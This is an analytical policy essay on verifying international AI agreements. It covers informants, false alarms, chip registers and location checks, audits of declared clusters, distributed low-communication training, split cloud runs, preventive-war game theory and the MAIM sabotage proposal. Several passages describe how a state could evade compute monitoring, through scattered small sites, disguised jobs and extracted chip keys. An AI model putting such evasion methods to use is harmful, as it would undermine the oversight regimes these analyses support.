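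The two largest alleged smuggling cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, both involved a mismatch of this kind, but it did not reveal where the missing chips were in either case. Such mismatches are better for showing that a hidden stock may exist than for finding it, and they work poorly for chips that a country makes itself.

### People who know

A hidden data center needs builders, electricians, suppliers, managers and AI researchers. Any of them could talk, and an informant can reveal the purpose of a building that looks ordinary from above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work among its six main layers of verification, and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

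The number of people involved matters a great deal. If each of n insiders independently has a chance q of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.5 percent, a project with 45 insiders has a 20 percent chance of exposure each year, and one with about 140 has a 50 percent chance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real value of q. q would be lower in a state that chooses people for their loyalty and watches them closely. Insiders also influence one another, so a group that believes in the project may keep its secret longer than the formula implies.

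Governments can try to raise q by paying and protecting informants. The American program for reporting securities fraud pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues report that three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. An engineer on a secret government project faces much greater danger than a bank employee and may have no safe way to contact anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. These interviews would give an insider a chance to speak, but Baker and colleagues warn that their value depends on how well other staff can lie.

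Verifiers could also track the experts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to designing and manufacturing its chips. It would be suspicious if several of them disappeared from public work at once. A project that only repeated published methods could avoid recruiting the best-known researchers, though it would probably work more slowly.

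### Why most flagged buildings are innocent

Even an accurate method of detection produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate buildings is a hidden data center. A method flags a real site 95 percent of the time and an innocent building 5 percent of the time. On average it will flag 0.95 real sites and about 50 innocent ones, so the chance that any flagged building is the real one is:

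0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 999) = 1.9 percent

The method is still useful because it reduces 1,000 candidates to about 51. If inspectors could visit all of those, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding the site. In an open race they couldn't visit any, and a government that acted on a single flag would be wrong 98 times out of 100.

Smaller sites make the problem worse, because more buildings resemble them. With 30,000 candidates, the same method would wrongly flag about 1,500 buildings, and each flagged building would have a 0.06 percent chance of being a hidden data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report which data centers Clymer's classifier missed, but not how often it mistook ordinary buildings for data centers. That false-alarm rate would largely determine whether the results of a nationwide search were usable.

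A different kind of evidence can narrow the list further. If a second method with the same accuracy also flags a building, and its errors are independent of the first method's, the chance that the building is the real site rises from about 2 percent to 27 percent. If a third such method agrees, the chance rises to 87 percent. But requiring agreement also increases the chance of missing the real site, because all three methods would flag it only 86 percent of the time.

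Someone still has to look inside a suspected data center. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites that their owners haven't declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already uses satellite images to plan its visits. An inspector can tell a cryptocurrency mine from an AI cluster fairly easily. A host government may object, sometimes correctly, that a flagged building contains military secrets.

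### Methods that fail together

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places. Suppose four methods each have a 30 percent chance of finding a particular site in a year. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. If they form two pairs, and the methods in each pair always fail together, the chance falls to 51 percent. If all four always fail together because the same precaution defeats them, the chance is 30 percent.

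Satellite and aerial photographs are likely to fail together, because both show only the outside of a building. An airplane gets a sharper picture from a better angle, but it can't photograph hidden cooling equipment. Customs data, bank reports and sellers' accounts all depend on a recorded sale, so none is likely to reveal a chip that the state took from its own factories. Tight control over staff would weaken both whistleblower programs and interviews, because they depend on someone being willing to talk.

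False alarms can overlap as well. A cryptocurrency mine has large cooling equipment and a steady demand for electricity, so it could look suspicious both in a photograph and in a power company's records. In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose that a second method also flags half of the buildings that the first flagged wrongly. A building flagged by both methods then has only a 3.5 percent chance of being the real site, compared with 27 percent if their false alarms were unrelated.

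Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, which is plausible for checking declared chips but less reassuring for hidden sites. Two of the layers are devices attached to AI chips or their networks, which a verifier can install only after learning where the chips are. Three others depend on people, although intelligence agencies can also break into computers and intercept messages. A verifier would do better to combine different kinds of methods, such as photographs, trade records and informants, than to improve three methods that one precaution could defeat.

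Even those methods become less effective as a site gets smaller, because a smaller site has less cooling equipment, makes fewer purchases and employs fewer people.

### How long a secret lasts

A project has to escape discovery every year until it finishes. If the chance of discovery is p each year, the chance of staying hidden for t years is (1 − p)^t.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Hidden after 2 years | Hidden after 4 years | Hidden after 10 years |
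|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 41% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |

If a project has a 20 percent chance of being detected each year, it has a 41 percent chance of staying secret for four years, and this falls to 6 percent if the yearly chance of detection is 50 percent. No one has measured the actual detection rate for hidden data centers, and it would differ greatly between a small site in a closed country and a large one in an open country.

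The time a project needs is easier to estimate. Developing a model like Kimi K2.5 with 10,000 H100e would take two and a half to six months of computing. Preparing the site would take longer. At Horinger, 20 months passed between clearing the land and opening the first building, though a smaller project in an existing building could start sooner. A total of about two years seems reasonable. If the risk of being found is 20 percent a year, a two-year project has a 64 percent chance of staying hidden. At the same risk, the chance would be only 11 percent for a project that needed a decade to overtake the declared developers, as the AI Futures Project expects under its proposed agreement. Slowing a secret project can therefore be as valuable as getting better at finding it.

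The risk is probably highest while workers are preparing the building and moving the chips, and lower once the site is running with a settled staff. Teague and colleagues and the Federation of American Scientists both find construction easier to observe than operation. A project that survives its early years may therefore have better odds afterward than the table suggests.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk of discovery also raises the project's estimated chance of staying hidden. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20 or 50 percent. The chance of lasting four years is then the average of 41 and 6 percent, or about 24 percent. Using the average risk of 35 percent instead would give only 18 percent. Several years without a discovery are also weak evidence that no project exists, because one may be hidden well enough to go undiscovered for that long.

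### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should focus on tracking chips, with searches for buildings as a supplement. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it had them. Such a cluster needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and several clusters might be able to work together. They accept that searching for buildings could be effective if verifiers only needed to find sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

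Tracking chips would also be less intrusive than inspecting data centers. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI. A rule that opened every medium-sized data center to inspectors would expose government networks and private records in buildings with no AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories made the processors for advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting there instead of examining thousands of buildings.

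A basic system could use existing technology. Each country would declare its AI chips and their locations, and a central register would record every sale or move. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, check a random sample of chips against the register, and install cameras to detect whether any chips were removed. They would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

Inspectors can often detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a country declares a million chips and then secretly removes 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips picked at random from the register, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent. The country could claim that missing chips had broken, so inspectors would need to see the broken ones too.

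Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the position, usually enough to identify a country but not a building. Each chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist tampering by a capable state, and expected more secure ones to take at least two years to develop. A tamper-proof device added to existing chips might be ready sooner, but installing it requires access to the chips.

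Tracking is much less effective for chips sold before it began. According to Scher and Thiergart, millions of chips already existed in 2024, and no central system had tracked them. A party that planned to cheat could leave some of its chips off the first declaration. Random samples wouldn't reveal the omission, because inspectors can only ask to see chips on the register.

Sellers' records would expose some of these gaps. Nvidia knows roughly how many H800s it sold to China, so a declaration 50,000 short would raise questions. The records are much worse for smuggled chips and for those made in China, where estimates of the total differ by hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents. For those chips, verifiers would have to rely on informants, intelligence and the search for buildings.

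If every new chip enters a monitored site, the stock of untracked chips stops growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that verifiers then only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began.

The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on when tracking starts. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Growth of 2.6-fold a year implies fewer than 8 million a year earlier and more than 50 million a year later. Nvidia's plan to require some data centers abroad to verify the location of their chips could help, but it would not cover Huawei's chips or chips already smuggled.

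## Hidden use of known computers and training spread over many sites

A complete register of AI chips would show where each one is, but not what it is computing. A party could therefore break an agreement without a secret facility. It could run a forbidden project on machines it has declared, much as Iraq hid nuclear work at an inspected site. Or it could train one model across many groups of chips, each too small to require declaration.

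Hidden use of known computers and training spread over many sites matter mainly under an agreement, since without one, a developer can train whatever it likes on its own chips. Rented chips are an exception, because the cloud provider can see part of what its customers do.

### Checking declared machines

In the checks that Baker and colleagues describe, the operator first declares its chips and the large jobs they ran, including the program, the data, the finished model and copies of the model saved during training. Because these are a developer's most valuable secrets, inspectors would analyze them on a small computing cluster rather than take them away. Both sides would guard the cluster, and it would release very little information, such as a pass or a fail.

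Inspectors then test whether the reported jobs took place. They pick two neighboring saved copies of the model at random, rerun the training between them and check whether the result matches the second copy. For a model that serves users, they rerun a random sample of requests. Even an honest operator's results may differ slightly, because AI chips introduce small random variations. In the few training experiments so far, these variations were small compared with the signs of a false report. Further tests, such as requiring the training data to be in random order, make it harder to invent a training history. The random-order test doesn't suit forms of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own data during training.

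The last step is to look for jobs that the operator left out. Meters show how many hours the chips were active, and inspectors calculate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run reaches. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 6×10^24 FLOP. At 35 percent utilization, the declared run would use 4.8 million chip-hours, and the remaining third would be enough for a secret run of 3×10^24 FLOP. But if the declared run could reach only 25 percent, it would use 6.7 million chip-hours and leave almost none unaccounted for.

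Utilization can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the engineers, so inspectors would look for other evidence. They could estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, or compare the pattern of power use with what the declared job should produce. Devices on the network could also record a sample of the data passing between chips, and software could check whether it fits the declared job.

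Small percentage errors matter when the declared stock is large. If inspectors can't account for 5 percent of a million H100e, 50,000 H100e could be in hidden use, enough to exceed 10^25 FLOP in a week. Baker and colleagues think external meters and network devices are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. That share would have to shrink as training methods improve.

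Much of this system doesn't exist yet. The table shows how far its parts had come when Baker and colleagues assessed them in 2025.

| Part of the system | State of development |
|---|---|
| Electricity meters and security cameras | Ordinary equipment, but it would need protection against tampering |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programs | Well established in other fields |
| Confidential computing, which lets two parties run a test without seeing each other's data | Built into some AI chips; the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot |
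| Signed records of what a chip has run | Limited open-source version |
| Reruns of training samples | Research methods with few experimental tests |
| Devices that sample traffic between chips, and software to interpret it | Still to be developed or adapted from existing technology |
| Analysis clusters guarded by both sides | Still to be built |

Confidential computing is the most advanced of the new tools, but its security is doubtful. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. A state determined to cheat would also have physical control of the chips, which the designers of commercial products don't usually plan for.

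Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't verify compliance with rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They propose two designs, one using the confidential computing already in some chips and the other adding new devices to the network. In both, the hardware produces a short code that commits the operator to a particular set of data without revealing it. The operator later submits the data to a neutral data center that the parties built together. Software there confirms that the data match the code and checks them against the rules.

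They think states might be able to design, build and install devices outside the chips within months, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. But they say the cost and difficulty of the network design at full scale are unknown. Baker and colleagues point out that precise measurement might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

An agreement that took effect before this equipment was ready would depend heavily on information from employees. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. Inspectors could show employees the parts of a declaration that concern their own work and ask whether those parts are accurate. This would make it hard to hide a project that involved much of a company's staff. A small, loyal team that repeated published methods on declared chips would have a much better chance of staying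 hidden, so the fourth premise is fairly strong for such a team until the technical checks work.

### Why training usually happens in one place

In a common form of large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own batch of data. Each group calculates how the model's numbers should change. The groups then average their changes, so every copy starts the next step with the same numbers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) explains that after every batch, each group has to send about as much data as the whole model contains. Data centers therefore keep the chips together and connect them with special high-speed links.

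A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A 400-gigabit data center link can send that in three seconds, but a 100-megabit internet connection needs 3.2 hours. Sending it once per training step for 100,000 steps would take 36 years over the internet connection.

A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces the number of exchanges. Each group trains alone for a number of steps before the groups average their results. Developers can also compress what they send. With 50 steps between exchanges and 150-fold compression, the 36 years in the example fall to less than two days. A 2025 version sends the model in parts while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

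The newest versions also cope with unreliable machines. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets groups of machines work at their own pace, so the others can continue when one fails. Models of several sizes trained this way performed about as well as those trained in the standard way. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by volunteers who joined and left during the run. The model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size.

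The measured efficiency losses from distributed training are small so far. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that Covenant's chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, and that compressing the updates 146-fold harmed the model negligibly. But the model matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which dates from 2023.

Covenant used 4.8×10^23 FLOP and was the largest published run of this kind when Rahman wrote in spring 2026. It used about a twelfth of the compute behind Kimi K2.5 and a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4. The 10,000 H100e in the earlier example could complete the same run in under two days. Nobody has shown publicly that the losses stay small at the scale of a frontier model.

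### Scattered training under a treaty

MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s. The draft also covers smaller groups that work together over a network, so scattered training would be illegal, but inspectors might have trouble proving that one small site was part of a larger run.

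Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what a violator could do with sites of no more than 16 H100e and 100-megabit connections. It multiplies the chips' total output by several efficiency factors. One covers the steps that each copy trains alone:

efficiency = 1 − α log₁₀ H

H is the number of steps between exchanges, and α gets smaller as models get larger. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps between exchanges cause a loss of about 9 percent. In most of the simulated runs, averaging many copies trained on different data causes a larger loss.

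A second correction accounts for the limited memory at each site, which can force the violator to train a smaller model than is ideal for the compute used. The fourth column below shows how much compute a well-planned run in one data center would need to produce an equally good model.

| Training compute after losses from splitting (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency | Compute for an equally good model in one data center (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
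|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 26% | 7.8×10^24 | $91 million |
| 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 15% | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The last row uses a different arrangement, in which two sites share each copy of the model.

Rahman concludes that scattered networks could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and produce models as capable as the current frontier. The simulations support the first claim much better than the second. For $3.8 billion, the violator gets the equivalent of GPT-4's training compute. Better methods would make the model stronger than GPT-4, but Grok 4 took more than 20 times as much compute as GPT-4. Rahman considers the correction for model size too harsh when model size and data are modestly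 mismatched, but here the violator trains on 51 times the ideal amount of data for its model's size.

The large networks are also far beyond anything tested. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, but the simulations extend these results to as many as 250 times more copies.

The 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the first row raises a different problem. Under the same assumptions, a single site at the registration limit could do about 8×10^23 FLOP in two years, so a violator would need only two sites to break the treaty. The fourth premise looks strong for a project that small.

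The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly growth in hardware performance per dollar, training efficiency and investment, each expressed as a natural logarithm. If any of them is high, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run later. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow them to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, which makes the longest worthwhile run 740 days. At recent rates, the limit is about four and a half months. In an open race, the 34-site network would reach that limit less than a fifth of the way through its run, so scattered training does little to help a weaker party match the frontier.

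### MIRI's proposed change

Some chips have much more memory for their speed than the H100. A site that uses them can hold a larger model without exceeding a limit based only on computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes that owners also register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

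Rahman estimates that this would reduce the largest model a single unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent more, although MIRI said in its earlier post that the change would nearly double the cost of training frontier-scale models. The change wouldn't affect the cheapest breach, because two sites with 16 H100s each would stay within both limits.

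The extra sites matter more than the extra money, because each one needs equipment, installation and repairs. Suppose each site adds one person who has a 0.5 percent chance of informing each year, the figure used earlier. A network of 34 sites would then have a 16 percent chance of exposure each year, and one of 170 sites would have a 57 percent chance. A state could reduce this risk by having a few trusted technicians look after many sites.

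MIRI thinks a violator would need tens of thousands of sites and would be highly unlikely to keep them secret. In Rahman's simulations, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 4,706 sites, and one of 10^25 FLOP needs only 34 before accounting for the memory limit. MIRI's confidence therefore seems justified for the largest networks but not for smaller networks.

Rahman also rates each countermeasure against private violators and against states. A chip register with location checks and a whistleblower program rate highly against private violators. No measure rates above medium against a state, and whistleblowing rates low. Monitoring internet traffic rates very low against both, because the traffic is modest and encrypted. Rahman expects the measures to work better in combination. An inspector who finds one site may also find evidence that leads to others. However, training that uses the newest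 methods can continue after losing a few sites, so inspectors would need to visit suspected sites at the same time.

### Runs split among cloud accounts

A violator that rents chips has to hide its training run from the companies that own them. Seferis and Fist consider a customer that splits a large run among several accounts or providers. The customer might train the model on one account after another, or on all of them at the same time while exchanging updates between them. It might also disguise the training as other work, such as a climate simulation.

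To catch this, each provider would record a job's total operations, its speed, the bandwidth between its machines and the data it exchanges with the outside. Providers already collect most of this information. A job counts as training if it exceeds set limits on all of the first three measures, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. If the law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for single jobs, to catch the pieces of a larger run.

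The system then adds up a customer's possible training jobs, combining those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total compute or speed is too high, someone investigates. Seferis and Fist argue that splitting a run into stages doesn't reduce the compute it needs, and that disguising a job can add activity to it but not remove any.

They ran no experiment to measure how many split runs the system would miss or how many honest customers it would flag. Their case assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each provider knows who its customers are, and that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The American rule of November 2026 helps with customer identity, but no international body collects such reports. Their case also assumes that a run of three years or more is harmless because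 the frontier will have moved on, which would not happen under an agreement that froze it.

Low-communication training is the main threat to Seferis and Fist's method. They think that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave noticeable traffic, since an ordinary training job exchanges nothing with the outside. The experiments they cite used models of up to a billion parameters, and Covenant has since trained one with 72 billion. Rahman calculates that each site in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP would need less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American household's upload speed of 57.

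At 40 megabits per second, a site would exchange about 430 gigabytes a day. An outside observer of internet traffic would have little reason to notice this, but a cloud provider knows which customers are using its AI chips and how heavily. A training run spread over many sites is therefore more likely to attract attention on rented chips than on chips the violator owns.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the pieces of a run could train with almost no communication. A developer might achieve this by training parts of a model separately and combining them at the end, though researchers have tried this only at small scale. Detection would be harder still if each piece could also be small. Governments might then need proof from the chips of what the chips had run. That proof would depend on security features that nobody has yet shown to be reliable against a determined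 state.

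## What a rival does when it suspects or finds a hidden project

A rival that finds a hidden AI project can respond in several ways, from exposing it to bombing the site, but often the rival will only suspect that a project exists. The party behind the project has to consider these responses before starting. The fifth premise of a secret catch-up is that this party would keep most of its gains after discovery.

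In an open race, this premise is fairly strong. A Chinese developer whose smuggled chips are found still has the model it trained on them. The United States could tighten its controls and prosecute the suppliers, but it would struggle to justify attacking a system a year behind its own. Under an agreement, the same discovery would be proof of cheating, and the rival would have to punish the cheater, leave the agreement or overlook the breach.

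### Why a promise isn't enough

Both sides lose something in a war, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one.

Each government knows things about its own strength that its rival doesn't, and it can gain by exaggerating or hiding that strength. A hidden AI project is private information of this kind. Its owner can't use it in a negotiation without revealing it. The rival can learn little from a denial, because a government with a project would issue the same denial as one without.

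The other answer is that a state can't always commit itself to keeping a bargain. Fearon shows this with a model in which both states know everything about each other. State A is growing stronger. In each period it proposes how to divide whatever the two states disagree about, and state B either accepts or goes to war. A would win a war now with probability p₁, and from the next period onward with probability p₂. A war costs B an amount c, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a gain next period compared with the same gain today. B does better by attacking at once if:

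δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole dispute is worth 10 over all future periods, and fighting a war would reduce B's payoff by 1. If A has a 30 percent chance of winning today, B attacks when that chance is about to rise above roughly 34 percent. B would attack even if A conceded everything in the first period, because B expects worse terms in every later one. The threshold is low partly because A makes all the offers in the model. Real states share that power and could probably tolerate a larger shift without going to war.

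B fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, not a later attack. In Fearon's example, the war over Kuwait, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it could have demanded a lot from a country that relied on oil. A state with far more capable AI than its rivals might gain similar leverage without threatening to invade anyone.

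Powell (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power is the basic mechanism behind all of Fearon's commitment problems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that both of his causes of war, especially the commitment problem, add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. By this reasoning, a rival has little cause to fight over a hidden project that leaves its owner a year or two behind the frontier, but much more if the project could overtake everyone under an agreement.

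Fearon also argues that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit the source of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. A state building up AI could let its rival control some of its chips, but it can only offer chips that the rival knows about or is about to learn about.

### When a rival sees only part of the arming

In Fearon's model, A's strength grows without A choosing to arm, as a country's strength might through economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in weapons. This changes the result, because the state could choose not to invest.

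They find that peace holds if the rival can see the investment perfectly. The weaker state doesn't start building weapons because it knows the rival would attack before they were ready. This requires that the weapons take long enough to build for the rival to act first, and that the shift in power be large enough that the rival would rather fight than accept it.

If a weaker state may be able to arm undetected, it is tempted to try and to reveal the result only when it is too late to stop. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro add that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely it is that their targets aren't arming. Their main example is Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 without finding an active nuclear weapons program.

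A hidden AI project only partly meets the first condition. A site may take a year or two to prepare, which gives a rival some time, but training may then take only weeks. In an open race, the second condition is doubtful because the project probably won't overtake the leader. Under an agreement that has frozen frontier AI development, the second condition is more likely to hold, but the danger of a mistaken attack is also greater.

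### The same decision from both sides

A simple model shows how the two sides' decisions interact. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let q be the chance that the rival discovers the project in time to stop it, G the gain from success, P the penalty after discovery and K the cost of the attempt. The weaker party tries if:

(1 − q)G > qP + K

With G = 100, P = 150 and K = 5, the weaker party tries only if q is below 0.38. A rival could therefore deter it by convincing it that two in every five projects would be found.

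The fifth premise changes this calculation because the weaker party may keep part of the gain after discovery. For example, it might already have copied a trained model to another site or become too dangerous to punish severely.

| Share of the gain kept after discovery | Penalty | The party tries if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0.38 |
| Half | 150 | 0.48 |
| All | 150 | 0.63 |
| All | 50 | Any value |

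In the last row, the party goes ahead even if discovery is certain. The timing of discovery therefore matters as much as its likelihood. Inspectors who find a data center before it is finished can still prevent the party from gaining anything, but if they arrive after training, they may find only the chips.

The rival's calculation depends on its belief b that a project exists. If it would lose L by letting a real project succeed, and acting costs C, it acts when:

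bL > C

With L = 100 and C = 30, the rival acts once b is above 30 percent. Suppose b starts at 10 percent, and the rival then receives evidence that would turn up 80 percent of the time if there were a project and 20 percent of the time if there weren't. This raises b to about 31 percent, so the rival acts despite a 69 percent chance that the other party is innocent.

A larger feared loss makes such mistakes more likely. A rival that expected to lose 1,000 would act on any belief above 3 percent, so it would attack on its original suspicion without waiting for evidence. Governments that take the most extreme forecasts about AI seriously would be the most likely to do this.

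A rival could attack a party that has hidden nothing, because it knows that a hidden project would leave little evidence, so finding none doesn't rule one out. The innocent party can open its sites to inspectors, but those inspections can't prove that it has no other sites.

Attacks on the innocent also weaken deterrence, because a threat deters cheating only to the extent that honest parties are safer from it than cheaters. If a party faces a 20 percent chance of suffering the same penalty when it has done nothing, its expected loss from staying honest is 30. It will then try a secret project whenever q is below 0.50, rather than only when q is below 0.38.

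The same model explains Debs and Monteiro's surprising result about effective wars. When the rival receives no evidence, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the weaker party always cheated, the rival would always attack, and cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. If the weaker party never cheated, the rival would have no reason to attack, and cheating would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the weaker party cheats just often enough to leave the rival undecided about attacking, which is 30 percent of the time with these numbers. Seven in ten attacks then hit an innocent party. If attacking cost only 10, the weaker party would cheat just 10 percent of the time, so nine in ten attacks would hit an innocent party.

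The harm a rival would suffer from acting (C) depends heavily on who the suspect is. Israel could bomb a Syrian reactor at a tolerable risk, but bombing a data center in China could start a war between nuclear powers. If C is larger than L, the rival won't attack even when it is certain the project exists. Against a great power, it needs a less dangerous response.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

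Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose responding with sabotage, under a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when they wrote the paper. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt before it succeeds, and the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

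A rival can escalate its response in steps. It begins by spying on the project. It can then sabotage it covertly, for example by having hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or the model. If that fails, it can openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power plant with cyber weapons. It could later launch missiles at data centers, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, it could threaten things unrelated to AI.

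Covert sabotage has a low C in the model's terms because large training runs often break down and their results are hard to predict, so the victim may not realize anyone has interfered. But this secrecy also limits its value as a deterrent, because a state that mistakes sabotage for bad engineering won't learn to fear it.

MAIM also applies to a leader's own projects. A weaker party that can't catch up might be able to stop the leader from pulling too far ahead. If it is confident that it can, it has less need to try to catch up in secret. It may still want a secret project as insurance, since the leader could improve its defenses.

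One objection to MAIM is that a state can't sabotage a project it can't find. The threat is most credible against a huge frontier project whose location and purpose are public. A hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e is much harder to target, and satellites are worst at finding such sites. The threat of sabotage could even encourage states to hide projects they would otherwise build in the open.

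States would also need to agree on which signs justify sabotage. AI capability grows gradually, and no clear line separates ordinary research from a bid for dominance. If the two sides draw the line in different places, one may continue what it considers normal work while the other prepares an attack. A state that acts early risks hitting an ordinary commercial project, but if it waits, sabotage may no longer work.

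Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections. Rivals could then tell a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers, without relying on spies alone. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory. In the longer run, AI systems might do the inspecting and report whether a project followed the rules without revealing its secrets.

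Burying a large data center to hide it could make construction take three to five times as long, which would give spies more time to notice it and saboteurs more time to interfere.

This answer is good for the largest projects but much less convincing for a small site in an ordinary building, which needs no digging and may never prompt an inspection request. The two sides would also have to agree on what inspectors may see and what counts as a breach, so MAIM would become a means of enforcing an arms control agreement instead of a substitute for one.

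A verified moratorium and deterrence are often close in practice. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes in his newsletter a list of American strategies that groups both under "denial". In both, the United States would halt its own frontier development above set thresholds.

### Two agreements and their treatment of cheats

MIRI's proposed halt and the AI Futures Project's Plan A both start with a deal between the United States and China and assume that each side will try to cheat if it can. They differ in how much AI progress they allow, which affects what a side could gain by cheating and what would happen if the deal collapsed.

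*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's version, under which the halt could last for decades. It would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP. An owner could keep up to 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips inside those facilities. The agreement would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the rules harder to enforce.

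Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, allows AI to keep improving. According to Astral Codex Ten, each government would send auditors to the other's data centers and use monitoring technology that would take one or two years to prepare. The governments would raise a shared limit on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on making more powerful AI safe.

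| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No new runs above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed up to a ceiling that rises over time |
| New methods | Banned if they advance AI toward superintelligence | Published, with a ban on using the most dangerous |
| Known chips | In monitored facilities | In audited data centers, with many more added |
| Main pressure | Sanctions, and suppression of outside projects by a US-Chinese coalition | Each side can destroy the other's new chips |
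| If the deal collapses | The race resumes from a frontier that has barely moved | The race resumes with far more chips and better methods |

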